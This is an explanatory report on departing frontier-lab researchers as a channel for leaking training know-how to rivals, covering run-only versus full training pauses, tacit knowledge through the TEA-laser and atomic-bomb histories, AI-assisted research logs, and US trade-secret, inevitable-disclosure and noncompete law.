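# Departing AI staff as a channel for leaking know-how to rival labs

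## What a frontier lab knows and how staff take it with them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available. Their researchers sometimes leave for a direct competitor, and each takes some knowledge of how the old employer trains its models.

These moves bear on the AI policy proposal that a lab should pause, meaning stop training more capable models for a time. A lab that pauses may lose researchers who want to keep training them, and those researchers would naturally go to labs that have not paused. If they bring the old lab's methods with them, the pause could speed up its rivals. The size of this effect depends on how much of a lab's capability would leave with its staff.

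Rivals cannot find most of this knowledge in print. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such methods increasingly go unpublished for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that public knowledge of how companies develop the most advanced models is limited. A rival may still be able to learn an unpublished method by hiring someone who worked on it.

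### How a lab builds a model

Most of today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by a very large number of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts these weights until the network produces good outputs. The finished product is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model.

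Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips that do this work, together with the software and infrastructure that keep them running. Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most compute. The network learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

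Post-training turns the rough model produced by pretraining into one people can use. It needs less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for outputs they want and penalise it for those they do not. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights at intervals. These checkpoints let the team resume after a failure or try several kinds of post-training from the same starting point.

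A training recipe is the data mix, settings, order of stages and fixes that turn computing power into a model of a given quality. Two labs with the same chips can get quite different models if one has the better recipe. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year (2 to the power 12/8), so a lab with methods one year newer could get the same result from roughly a third of the computing power.

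That figure covers the whole field, however, including ideas that researchers published. Any one lab's unpublished know-how must account for less than that, and nobody outside the labs can measure it directly.

### What can leave with a person

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat modern AI capability as largely the product of compute, data and algorithms. Compute stays where it is when an engineer resigns, even if that engineer knows exactly how to run a data centre.

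Departing staff can take only part of a lab's data advantage with them. A licence to use a publisher's archive belongs to the company that signed it, and a departing researcher has no right to take the archive. But she can take her knowledge of which sources were worth paying for and how the lab filtered them.

Algorithms, in the broad sense of techniques and design know-how, are the easiest thing for departing staff to take with them. Nobody will reproduce a complete training system from memory, since it may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but some tuning tricks can be explained to a colleague in a few sentences. An algorithm's size is also a poor guide to its value. Participants in the RAND study's workshop observed that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

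Model weights and checkpoints are files, so a person could in principle copy them, but no one can remember or describe them. A lab can also restrict where they are stored. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights included a rule at the second of its five security levels that weights stay on servers and off laptops. A lab cannot guard algorithmic know-how this way because that knowledge is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

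A rival that steals a weight file has a working model immediately, but that model goes out of date as better ones appear. A method gives the rival nothing to run, but the rival can apply it to each new model it trains. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain methods more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

A frontier model is the work of many people who each know a part, so one person who leaves cannot take all of the know-how. How much each person knows depends on the lab's own rules. The RAND study gives the example of an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who works on data and wants to learn about a recipe that another team developed. Under the lightest security, any employee with a login can open any code repository, so she could read the recipe itself. At the third of the study's five levels, a colleague on the other team writes her a summary of how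 the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, and she never sees its techniques or settings. If Dr Chen then resigned, a lab with the lightest security would have far more to worry about than one at the third level. A whole team that left together could recombine its members' knowledge elsewhere.

A training recipe is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. A departing researcher can't take these with her, so a start-up that hired her from a frontier lab might get little from the recipe. But a rival frontier lab already has its own data centres, data and engineers, so it needs little of what she leaves behind.

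Some methods are less useful to a new employer because they suit only one lab's hardware or one family of models and would have to be adapted. Others are visible from outside, so a new hire adds little. For example, competitors could see from a lab's products that it had begun to train models to reason at length before answering, and could start copying the idea without hiring anyone.

### Three ways of leaving

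People can take know-how out of a lab as copied files, as remembered facts, or as skill alone.

In the clearest example of file copying, a jury convicted a former Google engineer who had taken thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets, among them designs for its custom hardware and software used in advanced training, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Brittain (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar but so far unproven claim against an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. Copied files are the most complete record of know-how that staff can take, because they preserve exact settings and code that people forget. Copying files is also the method most likely to leave evidence on a company's systems.

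Departing staff can take what they remember without copying anything. Suppose a researcher recalls that her old lab got better results when it doubled the share of computer code in the last stage of pretraining. She can pass that on in one sentence, although finding it out may have taken the lab weeks of experiments. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their workshop notes, they recorded under algorithmic insights that a person can share them in a 30-minute call.

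Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences as the reward, is an example of how valuable leaked know-how could be. The technique made language models much easier to use. A competitor who had learned the core of it before publication would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

Remembered facts are hard to distinguish from ordinary shop talk in practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. A federal judge faced the same difficulty in June 2026 and held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

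A researcher who takes no files and keeps every secret still brings her skill to the next lab. An engineer who has looked after many large training runs may notice from small changes in the error rate that a run is about to go wrong, and may have a good idea of which setting to change first. She could do this at any lab, on a model she has never seen, without disclosing anything about the models she worked on before. Much of this is tacit knowledge, skill that a person can use but cannot fully write down. Abiri (2025), a legal scholar, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but do not stop tacit expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. He bases this argument on what the law covers and does not measure how much expertise moves with each person or how much the next employer gets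 out of it.

The RAND study comes closest to rating the channel as a whole. Its experts judged the risk from former employees to be real even when the secret is sought by an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. This is not surprising, since former employees already have the knowledge and nobody has to break in to get it. But only one of the 20 participants was included for expertise in AI research, and most of the others came from security. The experts rated the route's feasibility, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expressly do not estimate the damage from losing particular insights. Their findings are therefore good evidence that know-how can leak this way, but almost no evidence of how much does.

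### Two kinds of pause

The know-how that departing staff can take with them also depends on which work the lab has paused. In a run-only pause, the lab stops its large training runs, but its researchers keep looking for better methods through small experiments and work on data. In a full pause, the lab stops this capability research too, though it may continue to study the safety of its existing models.

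Research can be separated from large training runs because most of it does not take place inside them. Researchers try out ideas on small models first. They then plan the large run using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past results that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. The same division appears at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, which reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of one of its models and said this excluded earlier research and test experiments. Outside analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. That larger sum covers much more than research on one model, so the ratio between the two means little, but a ban on final runs would clearly leave a great deal of activity untouched.

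During a run-only pause, a lab's weights stay fixed, so its best model doesn't improve while competitors train better ones. The lab can still improve its recipe, which it can't do during a full pause.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put improvement from better methods at about three times a year, and growth in the computing power used to train frontier models at about five times a year. Over six months, a rival that kept to both averages would improve its methods by a factor of 1.7 (the square root of 3) and use 2.2 times as much computing power (the square root of 5). A lab in a run-only pause would miss the gain in computing power but might keep up on methods. A lab in a full pause would miss both and, by this rough arithmetic, end the six months behind by a factor of about 3.9.

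| After six months | Run-only pause | Full pause |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's best model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lab's methods | Up to 1.7 times as efficient | Unchanged |
| What a researcher who leaves then can carry | Methods up to date | Methods six months old |

These are averages for the field, and a paused lab would probably fall short of them. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and a lab that has stopped its large runs cannot find out which. Its engineers would also get no practice managing such runs, so they would gradually lose the skill described above even as the lab's list of promising ideas grew.

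A pause on only the largest training runs may therefore leak more know-how through departing staff than a full pause on capability research. A researcher who leaves six months into a run-only pause takes with her roughly six months' worth of new ideas that her old lab has not been able to test at full scale, and her new employer can test them. Someone who leaves six months into a full pause brings no ideas newer than the day it began, and the rival may have found many of them independently by then. However, a full pause might drive more people out, since it stops the work of everyone who does capability research, not only those who run the largest training jobs.

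The boundary between the two kinds has also become less clear. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from making models larger. A lab that stopped only its large pretraining runs could still make its existing model more capable through further post-training. Whether that would count as a pause depends on how the lab words its commitment. If post-training continued, the lab's staff would keep learning the kind of method that a rival can adopt most easily.

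## Written recipes, tacit knowledge and knowing what failed

A departing researcher takes with her facts that she can tell a rival and skills that she can only use by working for it. The two spread differently and go out of date at different rates.

### What a recipe contains

The data mix in a training recipe covers how much web text, computer code, mathematics and other material goes into training, and how the lab filtered each kind. The settings include the size of the network and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The order of stages matters because the same material in a different sequence can produce a different model. When something goes wrong, engineers apply fixes, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping a batch of corrupted data.

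A lawsuit has revealed a partial outline of one frontier lab's recipe. xAI alleges that an engineer named Li, who worked on reinforcement learning and post-training for its Grok 4 model, prepared a slide deck about that work for a job interview at OpenAI. xAI's description of the slides appears in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dated 15 June 2026.

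| Slides | Contents, according to xAI |
|---|---|
| 2 | Training recipes and checkpoints |
| 3 | Sources of problems in post-training |
| 5–7 | Experience with different recipes, and which methods gave the best results |
| 8–10 | Experience with different training methods, including specific features of xAI's internal training |
| 13 | Training for model behaviour |
| 14 | Problems found in xAI's model training |

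These are xAI's allegations, and the company did not file the deck with its complaint. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it unclear how much detail the slides contained, which was one reason it dismissed the case. The detail matters because a competitor would learn little from a slide that reads "we used harder problems later in training", but could save weeks of experiments with one that gave the exact schedule and the resulting scores.

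Five of the ten slides xAI describes deal with problems or comparisons between recipes. If the description is accurate, the deck covered much more than the recipe xAI finally chose.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). He had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science, and argued that officials should not direct research because it depended on personal knowledge they could never possess.

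Later writers kept the distinction but dropped the politics. In a chapter of his book *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing with Graham Spinardi, defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Their standard example is riding a bicycle. Most riders cannot explain how they do it, and parents teach children by showing them and letting them try.

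Much of what a lab's staff know is probably unwritten only because they were busy, and a new employer could get it simply by asking. But some knowledge can't be written down. For example, an engineer who senses that a training run is about to fail may be unable to say what she noticed, however willing she is to help. Her new colleagues would have to work beside her and pick it up gradually.

### Copying a laser

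In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, two years after first getting one to work. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise because the laser either worked or did not.

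Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. Every laboratory that learned the technique had been in contact with one that already had it, through visits, telephone calls or people who went to work there. Four of the twelve links Collins traced involved someone moving for a longer period, for example on a fellowship or a student placement. The person passing on the technique also had to have built the laser. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one, and both failed.

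The missing detail could be very small. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A physicist with only a circuit diagram, which was correct but did not show the length of the wires, would naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

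Some of the knowledge that failed to spread was explicit. The laboratories were competing, and scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. One laboratory believed it had to machine its electrodes very precisely and could not do so, while an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Collins estimated that co-operation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

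Frontier labs do not invite each other's engineers to visit, so hiring is their closest equivalent to the lab visits Collins described. A hire can also stay until the method works, whereas the visiting physicists often went home, failed and had to phone for help. But a hire owes her old employer duties of confidence, and few of the physicists had any such obligation.

The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Collins chose a new experimental field in which tacit knowledge would be easy to see, and he called it untypical of science as a whole. A training recipe is largely software, so an engineer can copy its settings exactly, without the risk of misplacing a physical part such as a capacitor. But a rival will usually combine those settings with different data and code, and perhaps different chips, so the same settings may not give the same result.

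### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to a much larger project, nuclear weapons design, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the skill, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to repeat much of the original work, even with the old documents.

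MacKenzie and Spinardi drew partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers among them said they relied on judgement they could not write down. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but couldn't. Interviewees thought a physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become a useful designer, and perhaps ten to train fully.

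The history of attempts to copy the American bomb bears more directly on departing staff. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had helped design the bomb and was spying for Moscow, gave the Soviet team a detailed diagram and description to work from, but nobody on the team had worked on the original. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed.

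Britain also had people with direct experience, since more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. After the war, some of them helped compile a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had not worked on every part of it, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the British bomb took five years, also longer than the original had taken.

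The British case is the closest historical parallel to a group of researchers leaving a lab together, and it suggests that even twenty people can lack important knowledge. But it is weak evidence about speed, because Britain, like the Soviet Union, had to build an industry to produce plutonium. Britain also had fewer resources than the United States and struggled to get skilled staff released from other work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from these histories how long the design alone would have taken. A rival frontier lab, by contrast, already has chips and data, its equivalent of the plutonium.

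MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several other objections to their own argument:

- Many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.
- The designers worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error. A cruder bomb might need much less judgement.
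- Later programmes could buy equipment that the first one had to invent. Iraq bought a great deal of it, though, and still had no weapon by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.
- Some of the skill is available elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry.
- Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, which made it easier to commit money and keep going after failures.

An experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, also poses a difficulty for them. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that the laboratory recruited three postdoctoral physicists who knew nothing about the inside of a nuclear weapon and asked them to design one without classified information. They produced a design, so explicit knowledge is evidently enough for much of the work that can be done on paper. They did not have to cast explosives or machine plutonium,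 the sort of practical work that had delayed the Soviet and British teams.

Dennis draws a more modest conclusion that fits all of these cases. A lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but the programme is likely to fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. The same is probably true of a lab that lacks some of a competitor's skill. It would eventually reach the same results, and the right hire would spare it some failed runs.

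Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise. This is an example of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to take in and use outside knowledge. Engineers at a rival frontier lab have already managed large training runs, so the lab may gain less from someone else's general feel for the work than from specific facts its own staff have not yet discovered.

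### Knowing what failed

Some of those facts are negative know-how, which is knowledge of which approaches failed. It is hard to get from outside because a lab's products use the methods that worked, and its researchers have little reason to publish the failures.

Suppose a lab has forty candidate changes to its recipe, and testing each one takes 2% of the compute of a full training run. Testing all forty would take 80% of a run. If a new hire knows from her last job that thirty of the changes do not work, the lab only has to test the other ten, which takes 20%. She has saved the lab 60% of a run's compute without contributing any method that works. These numbers are hypothetical.

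The hire saves less compute if the rival has already found some of the failures itself, which is likely when both labs have been trying the more obvious ideas. If it had tested twenty of the thirty, it would have twenty candidates left, and the hire would cut the compute needed to test them from 40% of a run to 20%. She may also save less time than compute, because a lab with enough spare chips could run all the tests at once and get its answers just as soon without her.

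Her information might also be wrong for her new employer. A change that failed on one lab's data may work on another's, or on a larger model. According to Collins, the Canadians who built the first TEA laser had received written and verbal assurances that the principle could not possibly work. If one of the thirty rejected changes would have been a major improvement for the rival, the rival could lose more by skipping it than it saved by skipping the other twenty-nine.

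Los Alamos gained an expensive piece of negative know-how in 1944. Its scientists had planned a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another, like a gun, but they had to abandon the design after discovering that plutonium made in reactors gave off neutrons at such a high rate that the bomb would probably fizzle. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that information from Fuchs and the published American history gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. Yet the head of that team, Yuli Khariton, said his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. A cautious AI lab might likewise repeat some of a new hire's failed tests before relying on her account of them.

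### A number, a fact and a skill

Whether know-how is explicit or tacit does not determine how much it is worth to a rival. A learning rate is highly explicit knowledge, a single number that a departing employee could remember for years. But the best value depends on the size of the model, the data and other settings, so the number may be out of date as soon as the lab changes any of them. A rival training a different model might only be able to use it as a starting point for a few small tests. A rule for how the learning rate should change as models grow is almost as easy to remember and would be more useful, since it would probably stay valid for several generations of models.

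The fact that a method works at scale is even easier to pass on. A researcher doesn't need to have worked on the method, or understand it well, to know that her lab used it in its latest large run and was pleased with the result. This can matter a lot to a competitor that has seen the same method succeed on small models and is deciding whether to risk a full run on it. Similarly, MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how Britain's first nuclear test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a bomb was within their reach, although it gave them no help with the design.

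Such a fact is worth most before anyone outside the lab knows it, and loses almost all its value at once when a publication or product makes it obvious. That might take a few months or much longer, depending on whether the method leaves any visible trace in the model. The fact that a method fails at scale may stay valuable for longer, since no product launch will reveal it.

The ability to diagnose a failing run is largely tacit, and a person who leaves can take much of it with her. Physicists in the 1930s often could not build cyclotrons, machines for smashing atoms, without a student of the inventor, Ernest Lawrence. Dennis describes how the physicist Merle Tuve hired one of Lawrence's Berkeley graduates to make sure his own cyclotron would work. One hire was enough because the rest of Tuve's laboratory was already very capable.

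An engineer who diagnoses training runs might still do it less well at first in a new lab. She would have to learn different monitoring tools, and she may have relied on colleagues more than she realised. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that weapons designers' judgement was partly collective, with senior colleagues reviewing every proposal before it went ahead. The engineer's skill should still last for years, although new hardware and training methods would gradually make it less useful.

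A rival that wants a quick gain on its next model would therefore do best with recent facts, which one person can supply in an afternoon. Hiring a skilled engineer brings a slower but longer-lasting gain, and she cannot pass on all her skill in an interview.

### When AI models do the research

A skill can also lose its value when someone builds it into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and train people to use it. AI labs may be moving in the same direction as their own models take over more of the research.

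Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

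All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code is also a poor measure of who holds the know-how, because a researcher may have worked out the whole method before Claude wrote a line. People remain closely involved at OpenAI too. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that someone had to intervene in over half of the company's successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

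Even so, the change could move a lot of know-how from people's heads into logs. An AI agent that runs an experiment can record every instruction, setting and result, including for ideas that failed. Few human researchers keep notes that complete. Anyone with access to the logs can then search negative know-how that used to be scattered among several people's memories. A departing researcher who copied the logs would take far more than she could remember, though at the usual risk of being caught.

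It is less clear whether she would remember more or less than before. She may recall few details of experiments she did not run herself. But a researcher who directs a dozen agents can see the results of many more experiments than she could have run by hand, and a conclusion such as "none of these changes helped on larger models" is no harder to remember because agents did the work. That conclusion would also save a rival just as much compute, because agents save researchers' time but each of the forty tests in the example would still use 2% of a run.

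By the late 1980s, weapons laboratories had put much of their knowledge into programs of up to a million lines of code. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that these programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half, and that it took experience to know which results to trust. AI agents might eventually learn that kind of judgement, which the old programs could not. The skill would then be partly in the agents' weights, which a departing researcher can't memorise. But OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities". As long as that remains true, a researcher who leaves will know which directions her lab chose and why, even if she wrote little of the code.

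## Trade secrets, general skill and the right to change jobs

A researcher who knows which directions her old lab chose may use some of that knowledge in her next job, but not all of it. Under American law, her old employer can stop her from using its trade secrets, but she may use her general skill, meaning the knowledge and experience of her trade, anywhere. Whether she can take the next job at all is a largely separate question that depends heavily on where she works.

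### What counts as a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the theft of their trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

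A trade secret can be almost any kind of information, including methods, processes and code, and nobody needs to have written it down. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, facts that an employee has memorised and novel combinations of public facts can both be trade secrets if they meet the rest of the definition. A training recipe could therefore qualify even if researchers had published every technique in it, provided nobody outside the lab knew the combination.

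Reasonable measures usually include passwords, restricted access and confidentiality agreements. The start-up Hooked Media lost part of its case against Apple on this point. It claimed that the make-up and skills of its engineering team were a secret, but it had told Apple much of this even after Apple declined to sign a confidentiality agreement.

A trade secret's economic value must come from its secrecy, and the 2016 Act changed who the information must be secret from. It replaced "the public" with another person who could profit from the information, which for a training method means engineers at other labs. If every frontier lab has independently discovered a technique, it is hardly a secret in this sense, even if no one else knows it.

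Negative know-how, or knowledge of what does not work, can also be a trade secret, since the value may be "actual or potential". The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted in some form, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The federal definition closely resembles the Act's, so a lab's list of thirty failed changes to its recipe could be a trade secret.

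A company that owns a trade secret must still prove misappropriation. One form is acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Another is disclosing or using the secret without consent, when the person knew or had reason to know that it was covered by a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival that finds the same method through its own experiments has not misappropriated it.

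A departing researcher has normally learned her lab's secrets legitimately, as part of her job, so she misappropriates them only if she later discloses or uses them. Her new employer can also be liable if it uses the secrets and has reason to know where they came from.

### Using one's own knowledge

The Ninth Circuit's instruction excludes the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" that an employee develops at work. Its commentary cites a 2017 ruling that people who change jobs may keep using the skills they gained, along with anything they learned that is not a trade secret. This is close to the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, but not identical, since a textbook formula is explicit and anyone may use it. Tacit skill is nearly always safe for the employee to use, partly because a company that sues has to tell the court what its secret is, which it can't do for something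 nobody can put into words.

Hooked Media v. Apple, which a California appeals court decided in 2020, shows how far an employee's freedom can extend. Hooked made an app that recommended other apps. After talks to buy the company failed, Apple hired three of its engineers, including the chief technical officer. According to commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish legal analysis, Apple gave the engineers work similar to their old jobs. Within weeks, one of them produced a detailed plan for a recommendation system much like Hooked's. An expert found that the two systems had similar source code.

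The court still upheld a judgment for Apple without a trial. In its view, the evidence suggested that the engineers had drawn on knowledge and skills they gained at Hooked, which California's policy of free movement allows. Hooked needed to show that Apple had improperly acquired its secrets or used them. Mondaq, another publisher of legal commentary, quotes the court's broader reasoning that letting a company sue a former employee for using "his or her own knowledge to benefit a new employer" would retroactively impose a noncompete on that employee. A noncompete is a contract term that bars someone from working for a competitor after leaving a job.

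The case does not establish that a researcher may use anything she can remember, although that sentence, read literally, would allow it. The court was applying California's statute and mainly considering what Hooked could prove against Apple. Under federal law, memorised facts can be trade secrets, and a researcher who recites a secret recipe to her new colleagues discloses it even if she has no copy.

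The employee may also face more legal risk than the company that hires her. Proskauer's *Failing to take proper precautions hooked media lets trade secret misappropriation claim*, a law firm's account of the case, mentions evidence that Hooked's former staff, particularly its chief technical officer, had kept technical information, opened it while at Apple and made misleading statements about how much they had. Even this evidence did not show that Apple had improperly acquired or used the information. In 2026 a federal judge took a similar view of a company that had, at most, passively received secrets from a job candidate.

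A researcher might leave a frontier lab without any files but still remember its latest recipe well.

| What she remembers | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| The exact data mix for an unreleased model | A trade secret if the lab guarded it, so she may not disclose or use it |
| Thirty changes that failed in her lab's tests | Also a trade secret, if the lab guarded the results |
| A technique that other frontier labs already use | No longer secret from those who could profit from it |
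| How to tell that a training run is about to fail | General skill, which she may use freely |

She will find these hard to keep apart at work. If a new colleague proposes one of the thirty changes and she replies that her old lab tried it without success, she discloses a secret. If she only suggests testing something else first, she may be relying on that secret or on her general sense of what works, and she might not know which.

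### Inevitable disclosure

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, some American courts can bar an employee from a new job without proof that she has taken or revealed anything, if the work would inevitably lead her to rely on her old employer's secrets. *Locating Inevitable Disclosure's Place in Trade Secret Analysis*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, places the doctrine between the settled rules that employees must not disclose trade secrets and that their general knowledge is not a trade secret.

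*The historical development of the inevitable disclosure doctrine* (Halligan, 2026) traces the doctrine's modern form to a 1963 case. Donald Wohlgemuth, who managed B.F. Goodrich's space-suit department, resigned to join a competitor that was years behind. Goodrich had no evidence that he had disclosed anything, although he had reportedly told a colleague that loyalty and ethics had their price and that his new employer was paying it. An Ohio appeals court still granted an injunction to prevent future disclosure.

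The best-known case is PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995; opinion available from the World Intellectual Property Organization). William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, accepted a senior post in November 1994 at Quaker Oats, which made the sports drink Gatorade. He knew how PepsiCo would price its own sports drink the next year and in which cities it planned to spend extra money to take sales from competitors. PepsiCo argued that he could not help using this knowledge when he made decisions for Quaker, though it did not claim that he had stolen anything.

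A federal appeals court in Chicago agreed, reasoning that Redmond would rely on PepsiCo's plans unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had left with the playbook to join the other team just before a big game. It upheld an order that kept Redmond from the job through May 1995 and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets.

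PepsiCo had to show more than Redmond's knowledge and the similarity of his new job. The court distinguished two earlier cases in which employers had shown only that skilled staff were leaving for a competitor, whereas PepsiCo identified particular plans for a particular year. Redmond had also misled his superiors by telling them he was still considering an offer he had already accepted, and the trial judge did not trust his promise to keep PepsiCo's secrets.

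A researcher who leads pretraining at one lab and leaves to lead it at another would resemble Redmond in some ways. She would know her old lab's plans for its next model and face many of the same choices in her new job. A training recipe also looks more like a traditional trade secret than a marketing plan does, since a rival could copy it directly. But she would be harder to stop if she had been honest about where she was going and her new lab gave her different work for a few months.

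California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in Whyte v. Schlage Lock in 2002. Doug Whyte sold Schlage's locks to Home Depot, which accounted for 38% of Schlage's sales, and moved to a very similar job at a competitor, Kwikset. FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief* describes evidence that looked much worse than in the PepsiCo case. Schlage accused Whyte of taking a copy of its Home Depot agreement and lying about it. When a court ordered him to return any secrets he had, he handed over a rubbish bag of shredded documents and some destroyed disks.

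Whyte denied taking any secrets, and the trial judge sided with him. The appeals court had serious concerns about the evidence but let that finding stand. It also held that Schlage could not rely on inevitable disclosure instead of proof. The doctrine would give the employer an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete" that the employee had never agreed to. WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law* adds that the employer had not paid for it.

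Employers in California can still ask a court to stop threatened misappropriation. The lawyer who wrote the FindLaw article suggests that the difference may be merely semantic, because much the same evidence can support either claim. But the difference matters a good deal for an honest researcher. ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Stop Trade Secret Misuse Before It Happens*, published for company lawyers, explains that threatened misappropriation requires more than possession of a secret and an employer's suspicion. A lab that can show only that she knows its recipe and has a similar new job should lose in California.

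Other states remain divided. Halligan, a trade-secret litigator who favours the doctrine, counted at least 17 states that had adopted it by June 2026. Federal law gives employers less protection. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1836, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job, and must base any conditions on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". That wording seems to rule out an order like the one against Redmond in a purely federal claim. However, two years after the Act passed, the law firm Holland & Knight (2018) still considered the doctrine's place under it unsettled. Companies can also add state-law claims to the same suit.

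### Contracts that delay a move

With a noncompete, an employer doesn't have to prove what a departing employee will do with her knowledge. California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872, under a rule now in section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 strengthened the rule. They let employees sue over void noncompetes, extended the ban to agreements signed in other states, and required employers to notify staff whose contracts contained a void noncompete.

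OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all employ researchers in California, so the ban covers much of the frontier workforce. A researcher there can resign from one lab and start at another almost at once, but she may not take files or disclose secrets. The law professor Mark Lemley says hiring many of a competitor's staff is not illegal in California, commenting on Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI in Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*.

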